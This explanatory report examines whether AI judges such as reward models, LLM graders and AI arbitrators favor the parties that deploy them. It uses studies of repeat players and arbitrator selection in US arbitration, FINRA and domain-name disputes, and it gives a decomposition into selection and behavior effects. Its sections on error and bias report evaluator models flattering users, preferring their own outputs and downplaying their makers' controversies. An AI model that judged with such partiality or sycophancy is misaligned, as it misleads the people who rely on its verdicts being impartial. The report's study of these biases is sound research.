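# Evaluator Capture: Do AI Judges Come to Favor the Parties That Deploy Them?

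## What does it mean for an AI judge to be captured?

AI systems now score the answers of other AI systems, supply the training signal for new ones, and draft decisions in disputes between people and companies. An AI judge is an AI system that gives a verdict or score on someone's work, conduct or claim for other people to use. The deployer is the party that selects the judge, sets it up and can replace it, and it often has a stake in the verdict. Evaluator capture means that a judge's verdicts favor the party that selects, pays or retains it, beyond what the merits of the cases explain.

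"Capture" comes from the study of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article on technology policy, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process by which special interests influence what the state does. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, uses "evaluator capture" for an evaluator whose revenue depends on the firms it evaluates. An AI judge has no revenue of its own, so the broader definition counts any undeserved advantage to the deployer as capture, whatever its cause.

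A customer of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, disputed a charge of about 60 US dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had produced no authentication record linking the charge to the customer. Lemon sends some of its customer claims to Kleros, an online system that randomly draws jurors from the public. Members of the Kleros team gave 99 such disputes to language models, with the same decision rules the human jurors had used, and described the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. In the card dispute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted that Lemon's defense was weak but ruled for Lemon on the grounds that the customer still had to prove the claim.

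This was an experiment, and Lemon did not choose either model. But suppose it had replaced the jurors with an AI judge and named the model in its terms of service. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14 of the 99 disputes. Opus 4.8 decided 11 of the disputes differently, ten of them in Lemon's favor, which raised Lemon's win rate from 86% to 95%. ChatGPT 5.5, from OpenAI, ruled for the customer in only three. Lemon could therefore have raised its win rate by up to 11 percentage points through its choice of model alone.

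The stricter model, Opus 4.8, was not obviously wrong. Lawyers often disagree about burdens of proof, and the model applied its theory consistently enough that one case moved toward the customer. The human jurors' decisions were closer to those of Opus 4.7, but that benchmark comes from an interested party. All three people who wrote the article hold positions at Kleros, which stands to gain if companies distrust a single AI judge.

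### Reward models, graders and adjudicators

A reward model is a model trained to score outputs, whose scores developers then use to train another model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the usual recipe. Each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The reward model r gives each response a number, and training minimizes

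−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first response is the better one. A gap of zero means even odds and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only the ranking matters, so the model learns whatever the people or systems who labeled the pairs tended to prefer. Those labels often come from other language models, which means that a lean in one AI judge can pass into the next. The developer selects the reward model and usually builds it, the outputs of the model in training are what it judges, and the developer relies on the scores.

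A grader is a language model that scores or ranks outputs against a question or rubric. Researchers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes it as a workhorse of large-scale evaluation. Whoever runs the test picks the grader, whether that is an academic group, a company that sells evaluations, or a developer testing its own product against its rivals'. The grader judges models and, through them, the companies that make them. Many more people rely on the result than on a reward model's scores. According to the map by Dave and colleagues, customers use benchmark scores as a stand-in for abilities they cannot check, investors direct money toward high scorers, and regulators watch public leaderboards because they cannot see inside the companies. Dave and colleagues also note that evaluators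 who take money from the developers they evaluate may have a conflict of interest.

An adjudicator is a person or system that decides a dispute between parties. Few AI adjudicators act alone. In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the software summarizes the claims, analyzes the key issues and drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The software still counts as an AI judge because the human works from its draft. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, it so far handles low-value construction cases on documents alone, with both sides' consent, though the association expects to extend it to consumer and employment law. The parties' contract selects the judge, and one side often writes that contract. Hinckley Allen's *AI Arbitrator is paving the way for the future of dispute resolution*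 warns that take-it-or-leave-it terms may lock businesses into AI arbitration they had no chance to negotiate. The award binds both parties, including one that had no say in who would decide.

### When serving the deployer is legitimate

A developer's private reward model is supposed to reflect the developer's wishes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference data are judgments people made under instructions, not ground truth like the answers to mathematics problems. If a developer wants brief, polite answers and tells its labelers so, a reward model that scores such answers highly is working as intended. It would be odd to call that model captured, because nobody outside the company was relying on it to be neutral.

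Advocacy is legitimate for the same reason. The card network Visa (2026), which handled 106 million disputed charges in 2025, announced six new or improved tools for disputes, according to FStech's *Visa rolls out suite of AI-powered dispute resolution tools*. One tool drafts responses for merchants and ought to take their side, as a lawyer would. Others support decisions about disputes, and favoring the merchant there would be a defect if the cardholder expected an even-handed review.

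Capture is grounds for complaint only when someone other than the deployer relies on the verdict as impartial. Sometimes the deployer has invited that reliance in writing. The *Character.ai Terms of Service* (2026), which govern a popular chatbot app, have users give up trial by jury and promise that "a neutral arbitrator" will determine their rights. The clause does not mention an AI judge, but a company that used one as the arbitrator would owe its users the neutrality it had promised. A company that told customers "our own claims department will review this, using software" would have promised much less, so its customers could still complain of a bad decision but hardly of a captured judge.

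Whether a grader counts as captured can depend on how it is used. A developer may tune a grader to its own taste and use it to choose between drafts of its next model. But if the developer then publishes that grader's scores to show buyers that its model beats a competitor's, the buyers are relying on scores tuned to the developer's taste.

Capture, as defined here, does not require bad intent. A company might switch to a newer model because it is cheaper, then find that the company wins more disputes. The customer who loses is in the same position as if the company had switched models to get that result.

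### Error, self-preference and flattery

AI judges make several kinds of errors that are unrelated to the deployer. The simplest kind is random error. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) gave four judge models the same instructions and the same 300 conversations. All four agreed on 70% of the conversations, and at least three agreed on 91%. The disagreements were concentrated in ambiguous conversations, and there was no sign of systematic bias in any one judge. Over many cases, random errors hurt each side about equally, and using a panel of judges reduces them.

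The Lemon disputes look different. If each of the 11 changed verdicts had been a coin toss, ten or more would have gone Lemon's way about once in 170 tries. That is good evidence that the two versions lean differently, but not that either leaned because of Lemon. The model would presumably have treated another exchange the same way.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs, related models or its maker more highly than others do. It is hard to measure because a model may also favor its own answers when they are better or when a hard question confuses it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favors its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model of about the same ability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also distinguishes a judge's preference for its own outputs from a preference for models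 of the same family. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models showed a similar tendency, ranking text from the base model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did.

However, an AI system that favors its maker in conversation does not necessarily do so as a judge. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. It also tested models from seven companies as judges and found no significant partiality toward their makers, with estimates between −0.005 and +0.016.

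Self-preference and capture overlap only where the deployer made the judge or is related to it. Lemon did not make Claude, so any preference Claude has for Anthropic does not benefit Lemon. But if Anthropic used Claude to rank Claude against its competitors and published the ranking, any self-preference would favor the deployer.

AI models tend to flatter whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had said yes, the models failed to say so 42% of the time on average. For an AI judge, what matters is whether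 sycophancy changes the verdict, but a reply can score as more sycophantic because of its tone alone. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite human replies to engage more warmly with the poster. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as more sycophantic.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines "moral sycophancy" as affirming the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. To distinguish this from capture, the customer and the company that deployed the judge can each present it with the same dispute. A sycophantic judge will side with whoever is presenting the dispute, while a captured judge will side with the company both times.

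A judge that favors whoever is asking can end up favoring its deployer, because the deployer is often the one asking. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when it arrives as a user's follow-up than when they see both positions side by side. A company might therefore benefit if its software sends messages to the judge as the user and sends the last one. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include a deployer.

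### Selection and behavior

A deployer can gain an advantage because it picked a favorable judge (the selection effect) or because the judge rules differently when serving it (the behavior effect). Simple algebra separates the two effects.

Fix a set of cases. Let b_j be the rate at which judge j rules for the deployer on those cases when the deployer has no hand in the matter. Let p_j be the probability that judge j sits under a random draw, and q_j the probability that it sits when the deployer chooses. Finally, let d_j be the change in judge j's rate when it serves that deployer. Under the random draw the deployer wins at a rate of Σ p_j b_j. When it chooses, it wins at a rate of Σ q_j (b_j + d_j). Subtracting the first from the second gives

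total capture = Σ (q_j − p_j) b_j + Σ q_j d_j.

The first sum is the selection effect and the second is the behavior effect.

Suppose one AI judge rules for the company in 60% of cases and another does so in 70%. If a coin flip decides which judge hears each case, the company wins 65% of cases on average. If the company always chooses the second judge, it wins 70%, a selection effect of 5 percentage points without any change in how either judge rules. If the second judge also rules for the company 2 points more often when the company deploys it, the company wins 72% and total capture is 7 points.

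The same formula applies to the Lemon figures. The company won 85 of 99 disputes when Opus 4.7 was the judge, 94 with Opus 4.8 and 96 with ChatGPT 5.5. Its expected win rate would be 92.6% if the judge were drawn at random from the three and 97.0% if it were always ChatGPT, so the selection effect is about 4.4 percentage points. The behavior effect is unknown, because the experimenters never varied whom the models served.

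These numbers are comparable only if every judge decides the same cases. Otherwise, a company that settles its weak cases early will look as if it had a friendly judge. The formula also measures capture only relative to the available pool of models. If every model on the market leaned 10 points toward companies, a randomly drawn judge would lean too, and the selection effect could be zero. Adding judges would not help because, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* points out, panels reduce the variation between judges but leave the biases they share. Only an outside standard, such as careful human decisions on the same cases, would reveal this shared lean.

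The two effects need different remedies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a set of proposals for outside bodies that would check AI systems, recommends that companies fund their evaluations without choosing the evaluator or otherwise influencing the outcome. Taking away the choice addresses selection but not a judge whose decisions shift once it learns who is paying, which is why the recommendation also rules out other influence. Either effect could also explain the repeat-player effect in human arbitration, where parties that return often do better than those that come once.

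A deployer's interests can influence an AI judge's verdicts in at least four ways. First, the deployer can choose which judge to use, which changes q_j even if the model behaves no differently. Second, the judge may have information about who its verdicts affect. *Context Over Content* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdicts change when it is told what they will mean for the model it is judging. Third, the deployer writes the instructions and often assembles the case file, and either may tilt the result, which would show up in d_j. Fourth, training data can make the judge lean one way before it sees any case. That lean belongs in b_j if every deployer gets the same model, and in d_j if the deployer did the training itself.

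## Do companies that arbitrate often win more, and why?

Arbitration in the United States offers decades of data on human judges whom companies can hire again. A company can write into its standard contract that customers or employees must take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They have to accept the clause to get the product or job. A provider such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA) administers the case. The two sides share in choosing the arbitrator, often a lawyer or retired judge, whose decision is binding. Proceedings are private and set no precedent. A 2011 Supreme Court ruling lets companies bar class actions, so each person must bring a claim alone. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021) cites an estimate that arbitration clauses covered 56% of non-union private-sector employees by 2017, or about 60 million people.

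Arbitrators, unlike judges, earn fees case by case, and the company usually pays them. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) found that the employer paid all the fees beyond a small filing charge in 97% of AAA employment cases. The AAA requires this so that employees can afford to bring claims, but it means the arbitrator's income comes from one side.

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided the parties to lawsuits into repeat players, such as insurance companies, who use the courts often, and one-shotters, such as injured drivers, who use them once. *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, a 2019 working draft by Chandrasekher and Horton, lists the advantages Galanter saw for repeat players: better information, expertise and ready access to specialists, and the chance to build relationships with people inside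 the institution. Galanter was writing about courts, where the parties do not pick the judge. In arbitration, the repeat player has a say in choosing the arbitrator, and the arbitrator has a reason to want its business.

### How large is the gap?

Lisa Bingham, who now publishes as Lisa Blomgren Amsler, did the first influential work on the question. In *Employment Arbitration*, Amsler (1997) examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared in more than one. Employees won far less often against repeat players. When they did win, they recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% against employers that appeared only once.

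But those cases were of very different kinds. Many of the claims against repeat players relied on a company personnel manual, which tends to give the employer more rights than a contract the employee has negotiated. *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2016) reports that in Bingham's follow-up study, employees won 69% of cases under negotiated contracts and 21% under manuals. The type of contract could therefore explain much of the original gap.

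Colvin avoided this problem by using only cases in which the employer had written the arbitration clause. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about such cases, and the AAA publishes them for the whole country. From 2003 to 2007 these cases produced 1,213 awards, and employees won 21.4% of them, with any award of money counted as a win. A repeat employer was again one with more than one case in the data. Employees received an average of $40,546 against one-shot employers and $16,134 against repeat employers, with losses counted as zero.

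Later studies divided repeat players into tiers, since a company with two cases differs greatly from one with hundreds. Horton and Chandrasekher's *After the Revolution* (2015) covered 4,839 cases that consumers filed with the AAA between 2009 and 2013. Consumers won 35% of the 1,407 awards, and the companies that arbitrated most won more often and paid less than one-shot companies. Their 2016 study of 1,082 employment awards from the same years found that only the two most active tiers of employers had a significant advantage. Even those employers did not pay significantly lower damages after controlling for other factors.

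*Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) then extended the work to 40,775 cases from four providers. The table gives employees' and consumers' win rates, unadjusted for differences between cases. Its figures for Bingham's study come from Horton and Chandrasekher.

| Study | Awards | Win rate against one-shot companies | Win rate against repeat players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler, employment, 1993–94 | 270 | 71% | 16% |
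| Colvin, employment, 2003–07 | 1,213 | 32% | 17% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher, employment, 2009–13 | 1,082 | 23% | 16% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton, AAA employment, 2010–16 | 1,659 | 24% | 21% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton, AAA consumer, 2010–16 | 4,570 | 48% | 25% |

The gap in employment cases falls from 55 percentage points to 3, and the 3-point gap is not statistically significant. The samples differ, so these figures do not establish a trend. Bingham's included negotiated contracts, and the 2019 study's included cases that companies brought. Simple averages also hide how employees fare against the most frequent employers. After adjusting for the employee's lawyer and other factors, Chandrasekher and Horton found that an employee's chance of winning was 14.9 points lower against these employers than against one-shot employers.

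Most repeat players arbitrate only occasionally. In the AAA consumer data, half of them appeared exactly twice, according to the working draft by Chandrasekher and Horton. Only 14 of the 5,034 businesses had more than 100 cases, and those 14 were involved in 37% of all disputes.

### Six explanations and what they predict

A company can win more often without any arbitrator favoring it. Colvin set out most of the possible explanations, and they make different predictions:

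- **Experience.** The company learns how arbitration works and which arguments succeed. Its win rate should rise as it accumulates cases.
- **Better lawyers.** A large company can afford specialists. It should do better in front of any arbitrator, and probably in court as well.
- **Settling weak cases.** The company pays off the claims it expects to lose, so the claims that reach a decision are poor ones. Frequent arbitrators should settle more of their cases.
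- **Company traits.** A large company may treat its employees more fairly, or may have a complaints office that resolves the good claims before anyone files. Its advantage should be steady over time and should not depend on who the arbitrator is.
- **Choosing friendly arbitrators.** The company learns which arbitrators lean its way and picks them again, while the employee has no such knowledge. It should do especially well with arbitrators it has used before, even if none of them ever changes.
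- **Arbitrators seeking to be rehired.** Arbitrators rule for companies that can bring them more work. This too should produce more wins with familiar arbitrators, and perhaps also in a first case, if the arbitrator treats it as an audition.

Only the last two explanations involve the arbitrator. Companies choosing friendly arbitrators is a selection effect, while arbitrators ruling in ways they hope will get them appointed again is a behavior effect. The first four explanations could produce a large repeat-player effect without any capture, so the win rates in the table cannot measure capture.

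### When the same employer meets the same arbitrator again

To isolate the arbitrator's role, Colvin looked at cases in which an employer appeared before the same arbitrator more than once. Employees facing repeat employers won 12.0% of these cases and 18.6% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

A regression that included both factors gave similar results. Facing a repeat employer cut the employee's odds of winning by 49%, and a repeated pairing with the arbitrator cut them by a further 40%. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so these reductions are not in percentage points. Employees had a 31.6% chance of winning against one-shot employers. From that starting point, the first reduction lowers the chance to about 19% and the second to about 12%.

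The pairing effect accounts for little of the gap in employee win rates between one-shot and repeat employers. If repeat employers had done no better with familiar arbitrators than with new ones, employees would have won 18.6% of all cases against them instead of 16.9%, and the gap would have been 13 percentage points instead of 14.7. Colvin nevertheless considered the pairing effect more troubling than repeat employers' general advantage, because resources and experience can more easily explain the general advantage.

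Researchers disagree about which cases to count. David Sherwyn, Samuel Estreicher and Michael Heise argued for leaving out the first case an arbitrator hears involving a given employer, because the arbitrator cannot yet know that the employer will return. Colvin replied that an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the employer in that first case too. Leaving out the first cases made the difference in win rates somewhat smaller and only weakly significant.

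The 2016 employment study by Horton and Chandrasekher found no pairing effect. Employees won 19% of cases with a repeated pairing and 17% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Horton and Chandrasekher suggested that the effect Colvin found was due to the advantage of very frequent employers, who meet the same arbitrators more often. In their data, 57% of the cases with a repeated pairing involved an employer from the top two tiers, compared with 20% of the rest. When they recorded only whether each pairing was repeated, and removed the employer tiers and all other controls, they found a pairing effect close to statistical significance.

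This is a good reason to doubt Colvin's estimate, but it does not show that arbitrators are unbiased. An arbitrator can guess that a national retailer will have more cases without having handled one of its cases before. If arbitrators favored every company that was clearly going to return, those companies would have an advantage with both new and familiar arbitrators. This would look like a general advantage for the most frequent employers, which is what Horton and Chandrasekher found.

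Chandrasekher and Horton also did not consistently find that pairing had no effect. In their working draft on consumer cases, they estimated that a consumer's chance of winning was 9 points lower when the company had appeared before the same arbitrator. That model used a single repeat-player variable without tiers, so it is open to the criticism they had made of Colvin.

Colvin thought the real effect of repeated pairings might be larger than the estimate. Experienced employees' lawyers sometimes agree with the employer's lawyers to keep using an arbitrator whom both sides trust. These cases count as repeated pairings, but employees should do relatively well in them, so including them would hide some of the harm in the other cases. Choosing an arbitrator both sides trust is normal in union workplaces, because the union and the employer both arbitrate repeatedly and either can refuse an arbitrator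 it distrusts.

All the pairing studies described here rely on AAA cases. Colvin warned that these may be a best case, because the AAA enforces fair procedural rules that other providers may not. The results may not apply to a provider such as the National Arbitration Forum, which state authorities accused of hidden ties to debt collectors.

### Do frequent arbitrators settle their weak cases?

The companies that win more often generally don't settle more often, which is evidence that settlement doesn't explain the gap. In the 2016 employment data, Horton and Chandrasekher found that the top two tiers of employers ended 68% of their cases before a decision, compared with 74% for one-shot employers. In their 2019 study, they tested five groups of frequent arbitrators that had won more than one-shot companies. One group settled less often than one-shot companies, three settled about as often,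 and one, in injury cases at a provider called ADR Services, settled more.

These figures count against the simplest version of the explanation. They do not show that the remaining cases were equally strong, because a company could settle fewer cases and still be better at choosing which ones to settle. The data also omit complaints that a company resolved before the employee filed for arbitration. A large employer with a good internal complaints procedure would therefore seem to settle rarely and win often, even if its arbitrators were fair.

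Almost all the evidence on lawyers concerns those who represent employees. In the 2016 study, employees without a lawyer won 7% of their cases, those whose lawyer appeared only once in the data won 19%, and those with a repeat-player lawyer won 28%. Selection surely explains part of this difference, since good lawyers can turn away bad cases. Chandrasekher and Horton found that employees with experienced law firms also settled more often than employees without a lawyer, which fits that explanation. The AAA data do not identify the companies' lawyers, so nobody has been able to use the data to test how much of the companies' advantage comes from better representation.

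A single participant can distort these results. In AAA consumer cases, people represented by the most experienced law firms did worse than people with no lawyer. Chandrasekher and Horton traced this to one firm, World Law Group, which had filed many baseless claims.

### Experience or company traits?

A company that arbitrates often is usually also large and rich, which makes it hard to tell whether it wins because of its experience or because of its size. The working draft by Chandrasekher and Horton, which is marked as preliminary, tries to separate the two using 4,570 AAA consumer awards. The draft numbers each company's appearances in order and puts that number in the same model as a variable for being a repeat player:

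chance that the consumer wins = γ + α₁R + α₂n + α₃n² + other factors.

Here R is 1 if the company appears more than once in the data and 0 otherwise, and n numbers the company's cases in order, so its fifth case has n = 5. The squared term lets the benefit of experience level off. If companies win because they learn, n should predict winning even after controlling for the type of company. R should explain most of the advantage if they win because of the type of company they are.

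In this version, facing a repeat player lowered the consumer's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, and each additional case the company had arbitrated lowered it by only a tenth of a point. Chandrasekher and Horton then replaced R with four tiers. Consumers facing one of the 14 most frequent companies were 21 percentage points less likely to win, and the effect of additional experience disappeared. Finally, they gave every company its own baseline, so each was compared only with itself over time. This required dropping the one-shot companies, which left 2,897 awards. Companies still showed no gain from additional cases.

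The result supports company traits over learning as the explanation, but it has two large gaps. The data start in 2010, when companies such as AT&T had already been arbitrating for years, so anything they had learned earlier would look like a fixed trait. A company might also hire lawyers who already know arbitration well, and their expertise would show up in the model as a company trait too. The draft does show that companies did not, on average, improve during the seven years it covers.

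The same test gives no sign that arbitrators gradually came to favor a company as it brought them more work, since the company's win rate did not rise with its number of cases. However, if arbitrators had steadily favored large companies from the start of the data, that would again look like a company trait.

In *Beyond Repeat Players*, Lamare (2016) applied a similar idea to the securities industry, using every employment award from the start of its arbitration system through 2008. The study covered the experience of employers, lawyers and arbitrators, and it separated differences between participants (such as a firm with 50 cases and a firm with two) from changes within a participant (such as a firm's tenth case and its fiftieth). Differences between participants affected awards, but a participant's growing experience had no significant effect except in civil rights cases. Lamare concluded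 that the system had power imbalances but that there was little evidence that firms systematically exploited it.

This is evidence against drift, a gradual change in how an arbitrator rules as appointments accumulate. If arbitrators had slowly learned to please the firms, their awards should have changed as they gained experience, and outside civil rights cases there was no clear sign of this. But a nonsignificant result can also mean that the effect was too small for the data to detect, and an arbitrator who favored firms from the first case would show no change.

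The absence of drift is also compatible with a strong selection effect. Firms could keep hiring the arbitrators who already favored them, which would shift the mix of arbitrators toward the firms even if no individual arbitrator changed. Egan, Matvos and Seru later examined how firms select arbitrators in this industry. For AI judges, checking whether a model's verdicts change over time would not be enough to rule out favoritism, because a deployer could have chosen a favorable model at the outset.

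### Would large companies win as often in court?

Employees seem to do worse in arbitration than in court. Chandrasekher and Horton put employees' win rate at about a third in federal court and half in state court, compared with 22% at the AAA. They warned against drawing strong conclusions, because courts and arbitrators get different kinds of cases and most cases in both settle. In theory, settlement could completely hide a bias in win rates. If both sides can predict how a biased arbitrator will rule, they will settle the clear cases on terms that reflect the bias, and only the close ones will reach a decision.

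Ware (2017), in *Enforcing Adhesive Arbitration Agreements*, objected more specifically that large companies may have the same advantage over small ones in court, or a greater one. If so, we can learn little about arbitration from the repeat-player effect. Ware found no published study that had tested this, so the objection is not evidence that courts show an equal gap.

Wintman examined AAA employment cases from 2012 to 2018 and found that the largest and most experienced companies had a significant advantage, but found no evidence that the advantage was unique to arbitration. This is an undergraduate thesis based on AAA case records, and finding no evidence of a difference in such data is far from showing that companies do equally well in court.

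As Colvin pointed out, the parties to a lawsuit are not directly involved in selecting the judge, so a company cannot build up a list of favorites as it can with arbitrators. Better lawyers and stronger cases would help a company both in court and in arbitration, whereas choosing who decides its cases would help it mainly in arbitration. A study that compared the same companies in both forums could therefore estimate how much choosing the arbitrator helps them, provided the cases were similar enough.

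That last condition is hard to meet because, as Ware noted, nobody can send the same real case to both arbitration and court and see which outcome is better for the consumer. AI judges avoid this problem, since a researcher can give a model the same case file twice and change only which party deployed the model.

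## What happens when one side can influence who decides?

The studies of repeat players recorded who won, but not which arbitrators the parties turned down. Three other settings show more about how the parties choose. In disputes between investors and stockbrokers, researchers have obtained the lists of candidates that the two sides chose from. In disputes over internet addresses, the complaining party picks the organization that runs the case. The National Arbitration Forum, which handled debt claims against consumers until 2009, depended on the filing companies for its business.

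### How brokerage firms choose arbitrators

Almost all American brokerage contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. The median customer asked for $240,000.

From 2007 to 2017, the parties chose an arbitrator as follows:

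1. A computer drew ten names at random from FINRA's roster for the area. Claims above $100,000 generally needed three arbitrators, so the computer drew three lists of ten.
2. The customer and the firm could each strike up to four names from a list, for any reason.
3. Each side ranked the names it had not struck.
4. FINRA added the two rankings together and appointed the arbitrator with the best combined rank.

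Before 2007 the number of strikes was unlimited. Arbitrators earn about $300 per hearing and nothing for being on the roster.

If both sides know the candidates equally well, leaning toward one side should not help an arbitrator get work. Suppose ten candidates are numbered from 1, who awards customers the least, to 10, who awards the most. The firm strikes 7 to 10 and the customer strikes 1 to 4, leaving 5 and 6. If the customer instead knows nothing about the candidates and strikes four at random, the firm still removes 7 to 10, so the arbitrator comes from 1 to 6. If each of those six is equally likely to get the case, the chosen arbitrator's average number falls from 5.5 to 3.5.

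To find out who leans which way, Egan and colleagues modeled the share of the requested money that the customer received:

award ÷ amount requested = case characteristics + place + year + arbitrator.

The last term measures how much more or less an arbitrator awards than others who decide similar cases in the same place and year. Similarity is based on characteristics such as the type of allegation, the financial product and the adviser's past misconduct. Because the measure is relative, it can identify the stingier arbitrators but not the correct award.

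Adding the arbitrator terms raised the share of variation in awards that the model explained from 19% to 55%. Much of that increase is automatic, because a model with so many extra terms will fit some of the noise. When Egan and colleagues assigned arbitrators to cases at random as a check, the model still explained 37%, so the difference between 37% and 55% is better evidence that arbitrators really differ. After a correction for noise, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount requested, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

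For 536 cases, the data also included the names on the original random lists. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. Since this compares candidates for the same case, the case's merits cannot explain why one was chosen over another.

Differences in the merits of cases could still distort the measure of an arbitrator's lean. An arbitrator who specializes in a type of claim that tends to be weak would look friendly to the industry while ruling correctly. Egan and colleagues therefore added much more detail from the case documents, until the model explained about 85% of the variation. The estimates for individual arbitrators changed little.

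Two other findings suggest that firms have the advantage because they know more about the arbitrators. When FINRA limited strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage in selection fell by more than half. Arbitrators chosen by customers with lawyers who specialized in investor arbitration also gave awards about 8 points higher than arbitrators chosen by customers without a lawyer. In principle, any customer could research the candidates, because FINRA sends a report listing each one's past cases, but only a repeat player can use that research again in later cases.

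### Why arbitrators might all lean the same way

Choosing from the list is only part of the firms' advantage if arbitrators change how they rule in order to be chosen. Egan and colleagues built a model of this incentive. Each arbitrator believes that some award b would be fair but can commit to a different award a. The arbitrator's expected payoff is

Γ(a) × (fee − θ|a − b|),

where Γ(a) is the chance of being chosen and θ is how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from the fair award.

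In the model, firms know every arbitrator's a and customers know none. Customers therefore strike at random, while firms always strike the most generous candidates. An arbitrator can improve the odds of being chosen by awarding a little less than the others on the list. The others have the same incentive, so the whole pool shifts in the industry's favor. If arbitrators cared only about money (θ = 0), they would all end up giving the lowest possible award, but a sense of fairness stops most of them well before that.

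If customers are informed too, the same competition instead pushes arbitrators toward the middle. Firms strike the generous ones and customers strike the stingy ones, so both lose work.

Egan and colleagues estimated that if FINRA appointed arbitrators at random, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the amount requested, or by about $60,000 per case. About 4.5 points of the difference come from firms striking generous arbitrators, and 3.5 from arbitrators lowering their awards to be chosen. Older, lower estimates still circulate. An earlier draft of *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be chosen and that random selection would raise awards by $40,000. *Why the binding arbitration game is rigged against customers* (Andrews, 2019), a Stanford summary of the research, put the increase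 at $50,000.

If every customer were as well informed as the firms, the average award would be about 60%, almost the same as under random appointment. A single well-informed customer could strike arbitrators as skillfully as the firm but would still be at a disadvantage, because the arbitrators on the list would already have adjusted to most customers being uninformed.

The model also predicts that some apparently helpful reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by 6 points, because being chosen would be worth more to them. Allowing six strikes instead of four from a list of ten would also lower it by about 6 points. Removing the arbitrators' career motive would raise awards by only about 1 point if firms could still strike generous arbitrators.

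The evidence for the 3.5-point shift is weaker than the evidence about who gets chosen. Neither comparing arbitrators with each other nor comparing new and repeated pairings, as Colvin did, can reveal a lean that all arbitrators share, so Egan and colleagues had to infer it. They estimated that awards rose by about 5 points after the 2007 limit on strikes, and they set θ so that the model would produce the same rise. That value implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by 1 point of the amount requested for an extra $100 of income. If awards rose partly for some other reason, such as the financial crisis that began around then, the estimate would be wrong.

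### When the complainant picks the provider

Trademark holders have more control in disputes over domain names. Since 1999, anyone who registers a ".com" address has had to accept the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), written by ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the internet's naming system. Under the policy, a trademark holder can take over an address by proving that the address is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the address, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith.

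The complainant chooses which of several approved organizations, called providers, will handle the case. The provider then usually appoints a single panelist to decide it, and the registrant has no say in who that is. Either party can ask for three panelists instead, in which case both parties help choose them. Providers depend on complainants to bring them cases, and panelists depend on providers to assign them those cases.

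*Fair.com* (Geist, 2001) reviewed all 3,094 decisions issued up to July 2001. About 90% of complainants had chosen one of the two providers whose panelists ruled for complainants most often: the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and the National Arbitration Forum. Complainants won 83% of the cases in which the provider appointed a single panelist and 60% of those with three panelists. Six of the National Arbitration Forum's 135 panelists decided 53% of its single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94% of the cases those six decided.

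A smaller Canadian provider, eResolution, stopped taking domain cases at the end of 2001 because its share of cases was too small to cover its costs. According to Pinsent Masons' *Domain name dispute body pulls out blaming WIPO*, the company blamed rules that let complainants choose the provider. It also suggested that complainants won less often at eResolution because registrants could easily respond online, so more cases were contested.

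Geist's critics made a similar objection. Many registrants never respond, and complainants win nearly all of those cases, so a provider with more defaults will seem friendlier to complainants. Mueller (2002), in *Success by Default*, found that registrants' ability to defend themselves affected the outcome more than anything else. Known cybersquatters, who register other people's brand names for profit, failed to respond in 70% to 100% of their cases.

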